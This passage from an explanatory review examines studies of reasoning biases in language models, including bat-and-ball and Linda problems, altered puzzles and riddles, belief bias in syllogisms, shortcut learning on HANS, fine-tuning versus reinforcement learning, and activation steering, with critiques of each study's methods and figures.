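In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave a series of models 150 questions of this type, plus 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) describes the same work, which appeared in a journal in 2023.

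The results are old, but they show a sudden change. The last GPT-3 model before ChatGPT gave the quick wrong answer to 86.7% of the reflection questions and the correct one to 5.3%. On all 200 questions, that model was right 10.5% of the time, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%. GPT-4 never gave the quick wrong answer to a reflection question. ChatGPT still got many of the lily-pad questions wrong, but 38% of its answers to them were neither the correct answer nor the quick wrong one, which suggests errors in calculation.

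Hagendorff and Fabi had research assistants write new versions of each question so that models couldn't repeat published answers. The assistants didn't know what the study was meant to show. The researchers also asked GPT-3 separately about the facts behind the false-assumption questions. It answered all of these correctly, so a lack of factual knowledge couldn't explain its mistakes.

These checks show that the models aren't reciting "5 cents", but don't rule out a method tied to a sentence pattern. The new bat-and-ball questions all give the total cost of two things, state how much more one costs than the other, and ask for the price of the cheaper one. A model could solve all 50 with a single learned procedure. GPT-3's accuracy across all the questions rose to 77.5% when the prompt included 45 solved examples. The researchers acknowledge that the reflection questions are similar enough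 for simple shortcuts to work.

The study also cannot show why ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved. Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that OpenAI fine-tuned the models on these tests, and more likely that general training in step-by-step reasoning helped.

### The bat-and-ball problem in three forms

A better test would add a question whose quick answer is correct. In the table, the second question is a reworded version of one from the 2023 study, and the third is the original with "more than the ball" deleted.

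| Form | Question | Solution | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? | b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so b = $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Isomorphic | Together, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200. The processor is $40 more expensive than the cooker. What is the price of the rice cooker? | r + (r + 40) = 200, so r = $80 | $160 |
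| Look-alike | A bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat costs $1.00. How much is the ball? | b + 1.00 = 1.10, so b = $0.10 | $0.05 |

A model with the original bias always subtracts the second number from the first, so it fails the first two questions and passes the third. A model that has memorised "5 cents" passes only the first. One that has learned to subtract and then halve the result passes the first two but fails the third, where it should only subtract. To get all three right, a model has to distinguish between a second amount that is a price and one that is a difference in price.

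Hagendorff and Fabi nearly ran the third test. When they removed the "more than" phrase from the questions, GPT-3 answered them all correctly. This shows that GPT-3 could subtract, but the test was easy for a model that still had the bias. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have been more interesting to test, because only a model that has learned to avoid the quick answer can over-correct.

### The Linda problem and token bias

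Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem describes a bright, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. It then asks which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

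The conjunction fallacy is judging a specific option more probable than a general one that includes it. *Meaningless is better (2024)* describes an early attempt to avoid the famous wording by writing about a woman in a colourful coat reading in a café. GPT-3.5 committed the fallacy on this version too.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, asked whether models that solve such problems rely on familiar words. They define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when the wording changes but the logic doesn't. They tested six changes on nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, most of them with several kinds of prompt. They used a program to generate new problems so that the test wouldn't include published ones. The last column gives the number of model-prompt combinations in which the change had a statistically significant effect,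 counted from the paper's tables where these give a full list.

| Change | Effect expected if models rely on wording | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the fitting detail ("active in the feminist movement") with an unrelated one | More accurate | 51 of 54 |
| Rename Linda as Bob in a solved example | Less accurate | 16 of 18 |
| Replace a celebrity's name with an ordinary one | More accurate | 19 of 54 |
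| Replace "all" and "some" in syllogisms with synonyms | Less accurate | 23 of 54 |
| Attribute a syllogism's premises to well-known news outlets and universities | Either | About half |
| Add hints, such as the name of the fallacy | More accurate | All |

For each change, the researchers counted the problems that a model got right only before the change (n₁₂) and those it got right only afterwards (n₂₁). If the change makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal, so the test statistic is

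z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

One prompt contained the Linda problem with its solution, followed by a different conjunction problem. The researchers then changed Linda to Bob in the solved example but kept its logic the same. Of 500 problems, GPT-4 Turbo now got 110 wrong that it had answered correctly before, and got 13 right that it had missed (z = −97/√123 = −8.7). Its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, and Llama 3 70B's fell by 47. The famous name seems to have helped the models recognise the type of problem. GPT-4o was unaffected when it answered directly, but lost 8 points when it reasoned step by step.

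The other results are weaker evidence of token bias. An unrelated detail makes the specific option less tempting to people too, so the first row largely measures the conjunction fallacy itself. For 360 of 400 problems, GPT-4o was right only when the detail was unrelated, but including three solved examples in the prompt removed this effect. Hints should help anyone who doesn't already reason perfectly, so the last row doesn't distinguish a weak reasoner from a model that recognises words.

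The paper's text also reports a significant effect of celebrity names in every test, but its table shows one in only 19 of 54. All the syllogisms were invalid, so a change in how readily a model answers "invalid" could be mistaken for a change in its reasoning, as in some of the belief-bias tests.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect with a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses. GPT-4 and Claude solved it less often when it used other animals, such as bunnies, instead of horses. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current models.

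### Famous puzzles made trivial

More recent tests change a puzzle so that its answer changes too. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious.

One original puzzle involves an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For a single colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of three at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three, so the answer is no.

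The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now the purple and yellow ones can simply pair off, which leaves only maroon.

For 64 of the altered puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same easy logic but a new story. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. A model that fails the altered puzzle but solves the version with the new story can do the reasoning, so its failure probably comes from the altered puzzle's resemblance to the original.

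| Model | Original (97 puzzles) | Trivial version (97) | Trivial version (subset of 64) | Same logic, new story (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the full set of originals. (The paper's text has this comparison backwards, but its tables are clear.) The four reasoning models in the table did much better on the trivial versions than GPT-4o, and o3 did best. All nine models tested on the new stories solved more of them than of the trivial versions. For o3 the difference was only about three questions, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any one model's gap.

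But the new stories didn't remove most of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% of the trivial versions in the subset wrong, and still got 34% wrong with a new story. If memory of the original wording caused nearly all the failures, the error rate should have fallen much further.

Human annotators checked each answer for material from the original puzzle, and their results suggest a larger role for memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 36 wrong answers to the 97 trivial versions. Thirty of them contained such material, and 20 of those reproduced the original solution almost exactly. The two findings are compatible if models can recognise a famous puzzle in a new story. A puzzle about fans who switch teams in this way is still recognisable as the chameleon puzzle, and a model that has learned the original proof may apply it there too.

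### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models, using 30 riddles from the internet with the trick removed from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

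The researchers gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave three riddles of each kind to 100 people.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles. Performance fell most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 90.8% of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle had a trick when it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the literal answer, but the other eight models each still assumed a trick in more than a third of their answers.

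The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the rest had no remembered answer to resist. People also saw both kinds of riddle in one session, which may have alerted them that some had no trick, while the models saw each riddle separately.

The researchers also ran all nine models without extended reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Their results therefore apply to recent models answering quickly. Those models might do better with extended reasoning, as the reasoning models in the 2025 study did.

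*BrainBench (2026)* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, though on brainteasers rather than altered versions of famous puzzles. Claude got 87% of the questions right in a category where a default assumption leads to the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 got only 47% right on questions about negations and exceptions, while the much weaker GPT-4o Mini got 73%. Each category seems to have very few questions, so these figures show only that reasoning doesn't make current models reliable on every kind of trick question.

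The problem extends beyond riddles to medical diagnosis. *MedEinst (2026)* tests models on cases that look familiar but contain a detail that changes the diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the familiar diagnosis in 60.9% of them. The paper found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness, which doesn't fit well with its claim that scaling makes the problem worse.

### Why models fail on look-alikes

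A model that answers "5 cents" when the question says the bat costs $1.00 may have recalled the familiar answer, read the question carelessly, or guessed that the writer left out "more than the ball" by mistake. These explanations call for different remedies in training.

The evidence for recall is strong. In the riddle study, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). General carelessness should lower accuracy on both versions, so it wouldn't produce this pattern. The result is a correlation, though, and the most widely copied riddles may also differ from the others in other ways.

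The mistakes also mostly pointed towards the original answer or towards a trick, whereas careless reading should produce errors of many kinds. In the chameleon puzzle, o1's solution shows that it had read the changed number. It added the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones and found the remainder after dividing by three. With 15 of each, the total is 45 and the remainder is 0, as o1 wrote. With the original 13 purple ones, the remainder would have been 1. Its final answer happened to be right, but it still used the complicated method from the original puzzle instead of simply pairing off the two groups.

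In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and classified the steps in models' reasoning, with separate labels for misstating a clue and for assuming something the clues don't support. They conclude that most of the mistakes come from remembered solutions and over-elaborate reasoning. The labels are a rough guide, because the model that assigned them agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

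The possibility of a misprint is harder to dismiss. Suppose 1,000 people mean to ask a famous puzzle for every one who means to ask a particular altered version, and one in 200 of them mistypes the famous puzzle as the altered one (both numbers are invented). Then five people type the altered version by mistake for each person who means it, and a model would be right to suspect an error. Many of the altered riddles also keep the question "How is this possible?" even though nothing is left to explain, which invites the reader to look for a trick.

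Fascendini and colleagues respond to a related objection, that guessing a trick is sensible because riddles usually have one. They argue that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick. This is a fair criticism of the answers, but it doesn't establish why the models gave them. A careful reader who suspected a misprint would say so, but Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the original solution without acknowledging any difference. The riddle study asked for an answer and one sentence, which left little room for such a comment.

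Telling the model that the wording is deliberate could separate the explanations. Its errors should mostly disappear if it had suspected a misprint, but many should remain if it recalls the old answer automatically. To handle ambiguous questions, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded puzzles when a model found an unintended but valid answer, and Fascendini and colleagues accepted such answers as correct. The altered riddles were still harder for the models.

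Guessing that an unusual detail is a mistake is much harder to defend in medicine, because the detail may be the evidence that should change the diagnosis. A model that suspects an error should ask about it before giving the familiar answer.

The natural experiment is another plausible example of over-correction without targeted training. In most of the riddles models were trained on, the obvious answer is wrong, and models now too often answer as if there were a trick. Fine-tuning on famous puzzles mixed with their altered versions might correct this, but Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether it would work and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles.

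## Why a correction reaches some new problems and not others

Any set of training examples fits more than one rule, and a model may not learn the intended one. The difference shows only on problems where the rules give different answers. To find out what determines which rule a model learns, researchers have studied the training examples, the training method and the models' internal representations.

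### Four kinds of syllogism

An argument can be valid or invalid, and believable or unbelievable, which gives the same four kinds of argument as in the SemEval contest. The examples in the table come from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025).

| Argument | Correct verdict | Verdict from belief | Verdict against belief |
|---|---|---|---|
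| All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; therefore some dogs are canines. | Valid | Valid | Invalid (wrong) |
| All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats. | Valid | Invalid (wrong) | Valid |
| No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines. | Invalid | Valid (wrong) | Invalid |
| All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; therefore no dogs are canines. | Invalid | Invalid | Valid (wrong) |

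Someone who wants to remove belief bias will naturally collect the problems that provoke it, those in the two middle rows. A model can get all of these right by calling arguments with absurd conclusions valid and all others invalid. It would fail on the first and last rows, which a biased model gets right.

Adding the other two kinds of argument makes this shortcut less useful, but how much less depends on how many the trainer adds. Suppose belief and logic agree in a share p of the training items, and that this share is the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions. The lowest average loss that a model can reach from belief alone, in bits per item, is

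H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With no agreeing items, the loss is zero, so the shortcut fits perfectly. With 5% agreeing items, the loss is 0.29 bits, still far below the 1 bit from guessing. The loss reaches 1 bit only at 50%, where believability on its own is useless.

A model trained on a balanced set can still use other shortcuts, such as memorising the verdict for each logical form. Balance also does not always make a model drop a cue that it already uses. After training that balanced majority claims but rewarded only accuracy, Qwen3-4B was about as easily swayed by those claims as it had been before.

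Invented words remove the cue instead of balancing it. A simple formula shows what that could leave behind:

log-odds of answering "valid" = a × L + b × B

L, the logical signal, is 1 for a clearly valid argument and −1 for a clearly invalid one. B is 1 for a believable conclusion, −1 for an unbelievable one and 0 for a conclusion in invented words. The weights a and b measure how strongly logic and belief affect the answer. When B is 0, the belief term is also 0, so training on conclusions in invented words can increase a but gives no reason to change b.

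The next table applies the formula to a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. It assumes that the model picks up only a fifth of the logical signal when the wording is unfamiliar. All the weights are invented.

| Model | Chance of "valid", familiar wording | Chance of "valid", unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (a = 1, b = 1.5) | 38% | 21% |
| After invented words (a = 5, b = 1.5) | 97% | 38% |
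| After balanced real nouns (a = 5, b = 0) | 99% | 73% |

The two kinds of training look almost equally good on familiar wording, but on unfamiliar wording the bias returns after training on invented words, because that training left the influence of belief unchanged. Real models are more complicated, and changing one weight in a network usually affects others. But the example shows how LLaMA-3 8B could have lost nearly all of its belief gap on the test syllogisms while remaining sensitive to belief. Testing the fine-tuned model on hard arguments with real nouns would show whether it did.

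### The word-overlap shortcut

The clearest experiments on competing rules predate chatbots and concern textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first.

The standard training set, MNLI, mostly supports this rule. Among its 392,702 examples, the researchers found 2,158 in which the rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Of those 261, 133 are weak evidence against the rule because only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and add an exception for negation.

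The researchers built a test called HANS, which the Habib University team later added to its syllogisms. It has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. The overlap rule works in half of the templates and fails in the other half. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right where the rule works, but in most cases their accuracy was below 10% where it fails.

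BERT, a language model from 2018, was the best of the four. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet other research had found that BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT probably had the information it needed, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for this task.

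McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS. Every model except one that ignores word order then scored almost perfectly on the test. But the extra examples used the same 30 templates as the test, so the models could have memorised the templates. They therefore left some templates out of training and tested BERT on those.

BERT did well on some of the missing templates, including sentences that begin with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which implies "The actor advised the lawyer". Without the extra training, the models had almost always been right when the answer was "yes". The training set still had many passives that don't imply the second sentence, so BERT had apparently learned that a passive means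 "no". We would expect this over-correction from the four-cell argument when one kind of example is missing.

The correction also transferred to another group's dataset, which uses new vocabulary and a construction that HANS doesn't contain, comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". BERT improved greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because most HANS sentences are short.

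### Corrections that damage the original skill

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, asked how quickly a model can recover from such failures. They took models that did well on an ordinary test and badly on a harder variant, then fine-tuned them on a few examples of the variant. The first five rows of the table give results for ESIM, an entailment model, and the last row gives results for BiDAF, which answers questions about a passage.

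| What makes the variant harder | Gap between the two tests | Original test |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Little change |
| "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Little change |
| Misspelled words | Mostly unchanged | Little change |
| A much longer first sentence | Mostly unchanged | Little change |
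| Arithmetic | Closed with 100 examples | Substantial fall |
| A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Over 60% closed with 400 examples | 7% fall |

The first two failures came from a gap in the training data that a hundred examples could fill. The arithmetic result is as good as those two only if one ignores the original test, and a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from a hundred examples. In 35% of the arithmetic items, the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and in 95% of these the right answer is "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Three simple rules of this kind get more than 80% of the items right. The same rules cause errors elsewhere, because "more than" does not predict the answer in ordinary sentences.

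The misleading sentences had a similar flaw because they always came last. Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who created them, had already found that a model could learn to ignore the final sentence of any passage. The majority claims in the Qwen3 experiment also always appeared in the same position.

A lower score on the original test is therefore a useful warning that a correction relies on a shortcut. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the same trade-off in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on questions about tables. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 examples with altered facts improved its answers to such examples but worsened its answers to the original ones. Most of the bias corrections described earlier lack an equally simple way to check whether the model still gets right what it got right before training.

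### Which kinds of variety help

A model can pass both of Liu and colleagues' tests and still have learned something narrow if the new test items resemble the new training items. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) therefore trained BERT on one kind of sentence and tested it on another, changing one property at a time.

After BERT was trained to treat "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" as having the same meaning, it did about as well on verbs missing from the training set as on those in it. But it did worse on long, complex sentences when trained only on short, simple ones than when trained on complex ones. The training set therefore needed complex sentences, but adding more verbs would have helped little.

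The result was the opposite for numbers, where BERT had to learn, for example, that "more than 7 years" implies "more than 2 years". Sentence complexity made little difference, at most 3.2 percentage points after 3,000 examples, but the range of the numbers mattered a great deal. A model trained on numbers from 30 to 49 did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it had mostly memorised which number was larger in particular pairs.

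By this account, variety helps when it covers a property that the model doesn't already generalise across. That fits the syllogism experiments, where models trained on invented nouns also handled real ones, much as BERT generalised across verbs. Argument length behaved more like numbers did for BERT, since models trained without short arguments lost 15 to 34 points on them.

This explanation also fits some later results with larger models. Training GPT-3.5 on varied phrasings of a user's suggestion helped it resist new cues but didn't help it answer reworded questions consistently. Training Llama-3.1-8B on two information-gathering tasks didn't help it with a third.

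However, GPT-3.5 also became less sensitive to a black square beside the right answers. Variety in the training cues doesn't explain this, since every cue was an opinion expressed in words. The model must have learned something broader than those examples required.

### Does supervised training only memorise?

The examples also can't explain why two models trained on the same problems generalise differently. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to the training method. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks with either supervised training or reinforcement learning, then changed a rule in the prompt.

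In the first task, the model combined the numbers on four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model found its way through a city, using compass directions during training and terms such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Each task had two versions, one in text and one with images. Both methods started from the same model, which already had some supervised training, and used the same amount of computation.

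| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. Every score rose with reinforcement learning and fell with supervised training. The same happened when the rules stayed fixed but the images changed. After training on New York routes, the reinforcement-trained model improved from 16.7% to 77.8% on routes in other cities, while the supervised one fell to 11.1%.

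The results are consistent, but "memorises" and "generalises" are strong words for them. Reinforcement learning raised the score with the new card values by only about three points, and the model still failed on most hands. The supervised model's navigation score probably fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because it kept giving compass directions when the prompt asked for left and right, not because it forgot how to navigate. The researchers describe a model that kept applying the old rule after too much supervised training, and reinforcement learning couldn't repair it afterwards.

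As with competing rules, the model didn't have to use that part of the prompt because the rule never changed during training. But the rule didn't change during reinforcement learning either, so this can't explain the difference between the methods. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which may disturb its existing abilities less. In sycophancy training, Gemini lost much of its general knowledge when it trained on a weaker model's answers but almost none when it trained on its own, which gives this idea some support.

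Feedback also contributed to the advantage. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer and the model could try again. The score with the new card values rose by 0.48 points with one check and by 5.99 with ten. But when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised training, reinforcement learning failed in every run on the card task because the program couldn't score the base model's rambling answers. And on the card task with images, supervised training did worse than reinforcement learning even under the original rule, so its low score there may reflect a failure to learn the task.

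*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning in models that handle images and text. It looks for the cause in the data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised examples. It also notes that supervised training on another model's answers has sometimes matched or beaten reinforcement learning.

The work on biases doesn't support a simple division between reinforcement learning and supervised training either. In the fairer of the two comparisons on false cues, reinforcement learning transferred better in only one of two models. Supervised training on a Bayesian program's flight recommendations carried over to hotels and shopping, which shouldn't happen if supervised training can only memorise. How the example answers were produced seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

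### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

Supervised training has a documented weakness with new facts. In the 2025 study that tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on nonsense syllogisms, Lampinen and colleagues also trained the model on sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, these sentences always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...". The researchers then gave the model the description and asked for the name.

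After fine-tuning, the model got almost none of these right. It always preferred names that had followed a description somewhere in the training data, whatever the question was. When the researchers put the whole training set in the prompt instead, the model answered the same questions easily. It could evidently draw the inference, but not from the facts as fine-tuning had stored them.

To remedy this, the researchers had a model draw the inferences before training. They put the training documents in its prompt, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and further consequences, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked about as well on the reversed questions as putting all the documents in the prompt, and better on some other tests. Neither method helped much with questions about a category that the training data mentioned only once.

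A trainer could expand a set of corrective examples in the same way, by having a model paraphrase each syllogism, list its other valid conclusions and alter a premise so that the verdict changes. The study didn't try this with reasoning biases. Its findings also don't imply that examples in a prompt correct biases better than fine-tuning does. LLaMA-3 8B did far worse with five solved syllogisms in its prompt than after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning used 6,400.

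The celebrity result helps explain why a correction might fail when the question takes another form. It doesn't explain why an old bias would return, because the model hadn't previously learned anything about these people that could conflict with the new facts.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

The study that supplied the labrador examples looked for the source of belief bias inside the models. Its authors, who include two from the invented-word study, used ten Qwen and Gemma models. As in *CogBias*, they took the difference between two average activations as a direction. Their validity vector compares arguments that the model called valid with arguments that it called invalid, and their plausibility vector compares single statements that it called true with ones that it called false. Adding or subtracting either vector in the late layers reversed most of the corresponding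 judgements. (Late layers may not matter in the same way for every bias, since the words of an anchor affected Llama's answer only in the first half of its layers.)

The vectors for validity and plausibility pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models. The similarity between validity and harmlessness, or between validity and whether one category includes another, was at most 0.17 in absolute value. Plausibility vectors also changed verdicts on validity, and validity vectors changed judgements of truth. Across 57 combinations of models and prompts, greater similarity between validity and plausibility went with greater belief bias (p = 0.017).

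Part of that correlation may come from the method. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's verdicts rather than by whether they were actually valid. A biased model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, so its "valid" group contains more such arguments. Based on the published accuracies, roughly two-thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had believable conclusions, compared with a little over a third of those it called invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages will therefore partly reflect plausibility, and more so in models with a stronger bias.

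The plausibility vector doesn't have this problem, because it comes from statements without any argument. Its effect on verdicts is therefore better evidence that the two judgements share something. But the vectors work only in late layers, close to the model's output, and "true" and "valid" are related words, so the overlap may lie partly in the answer words rather than the concepts.

The researchers suggest that models learn this overlap because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. If so, the original training data, like an unbalanced corrective set, contained too few valid arguments for absurd conclusions.

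Such an overlap would explain why belief bias appears with so many different nouns and forms of argument. It doesn't explain why step-by-step reasoning helps. Such reasoning cut the belief gap of Qwen2.5-32B from 35 percentage points to about 10, but across the models it didn't significantly change the similarity of the vectors. The overlap also doesn't explain atmosphere errors, which are common even when no conclusion is more believable than another.

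The study suggests testing corrective training by checking whether it makes the model's vectors for validity and plausibility less similar. If it does, the correction should reach any problem that relies on those representations. If the vectors remain as similar as before, the model has probably learned a response to familiar items. The study examined only models without corrective training, so it doesn't show which of these happens.

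### Steering away from belief

The researchers also tried to separate the two judgements without training. They subtracted a model's average activation on plausibility questions from its average on validity questions, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged new arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

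These two figures reveal a cost. The study defines the content effect as average accuracy where belief and logic agree minus average accuracy where they conflict. If overall accuracy is the mean of the two, as it is in the results without steering, then

accuracy where they agree = overall accuracy + ½ × content effect

accuracy where they conflict = overall accuracy − ½ × content effect

Steering therefore raised accuracy on the conflicting arguments from 64% to 79% but lowered it on the agreeing ones from 99% to 86%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were more evenly split between the two kinds of argument. Steering worked better on Qwen3-14B, raising overall accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7% and reducing the content effect from 21.3 points to 4.3. But the study reports exactly the same accuracy, 96.70%, for step-by-step reasoning without steering, which may be a copying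 error.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, ran wider tests on eight smaller models. Their steering vector was the difference between activations that led to correct verdicts and those that led to wrong ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and cut the content effect from 44 points to 6. In two other models, steering did not help at any strength when the prompt contained no solved examples. The published results use the best strength for each model, apparently chosen on the test items, so they are probably somewhat too good.

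The vector may also act on something other than belief. Steering one way generally made the models more accurate on valid arguments, and steering the other way made them more accurate on invalid ones. This would happen if the vector mainly changed how readily a model answers "valid". Such a change would affect the study's content effect, as it would the contest's measure.

For the two models that didn't respond, the researchers chose the steering direction separately for each argument. One version finds the training arguments with the most similar activations, uses their labels to predict whether the new argument is valid, and steers the model towards that verdict. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 78% to 93%. Since the prediction largely determines the answer, the method is more like adding a separate classifier than removing a bias. It does show that the model's activations contain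 information about validity that the model doesn't use in its answers, much as BERT could identify subjects and objects without using them to judge entailment.

Valentino and colleagues calculated the steering vectors with one wording of the instructions, and the benefit carried over well to paraphrases. Transfer to other reasoning tasks was much weaker. These were ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model can detect when a formally correct inference conflicts with the facts.

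| Model | ProntoQA, before | ProntoQA, steered | Rulebreakers, before | Rulebreakers, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% | 53.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% | 52.2% | 92.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The researchers write that the vectors "generalise well", especially on ProntoQA, but only two of the six scores rose, and three fell. Rulebreakers is a useful test for over-correction because its problems resemble belief-bias problems, but a model that had learned to ignore content altogether should do worse on them. Gemma's score did fall on Rulebreakers, but it fell even more on ProntoQA, where ignoring content should do no harm. Steering also made Gemma 9% to 12% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, compared with 2% to 4% for the other two models. General damage is therefore a likelier cause of Gemma's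 losses than over-correction.
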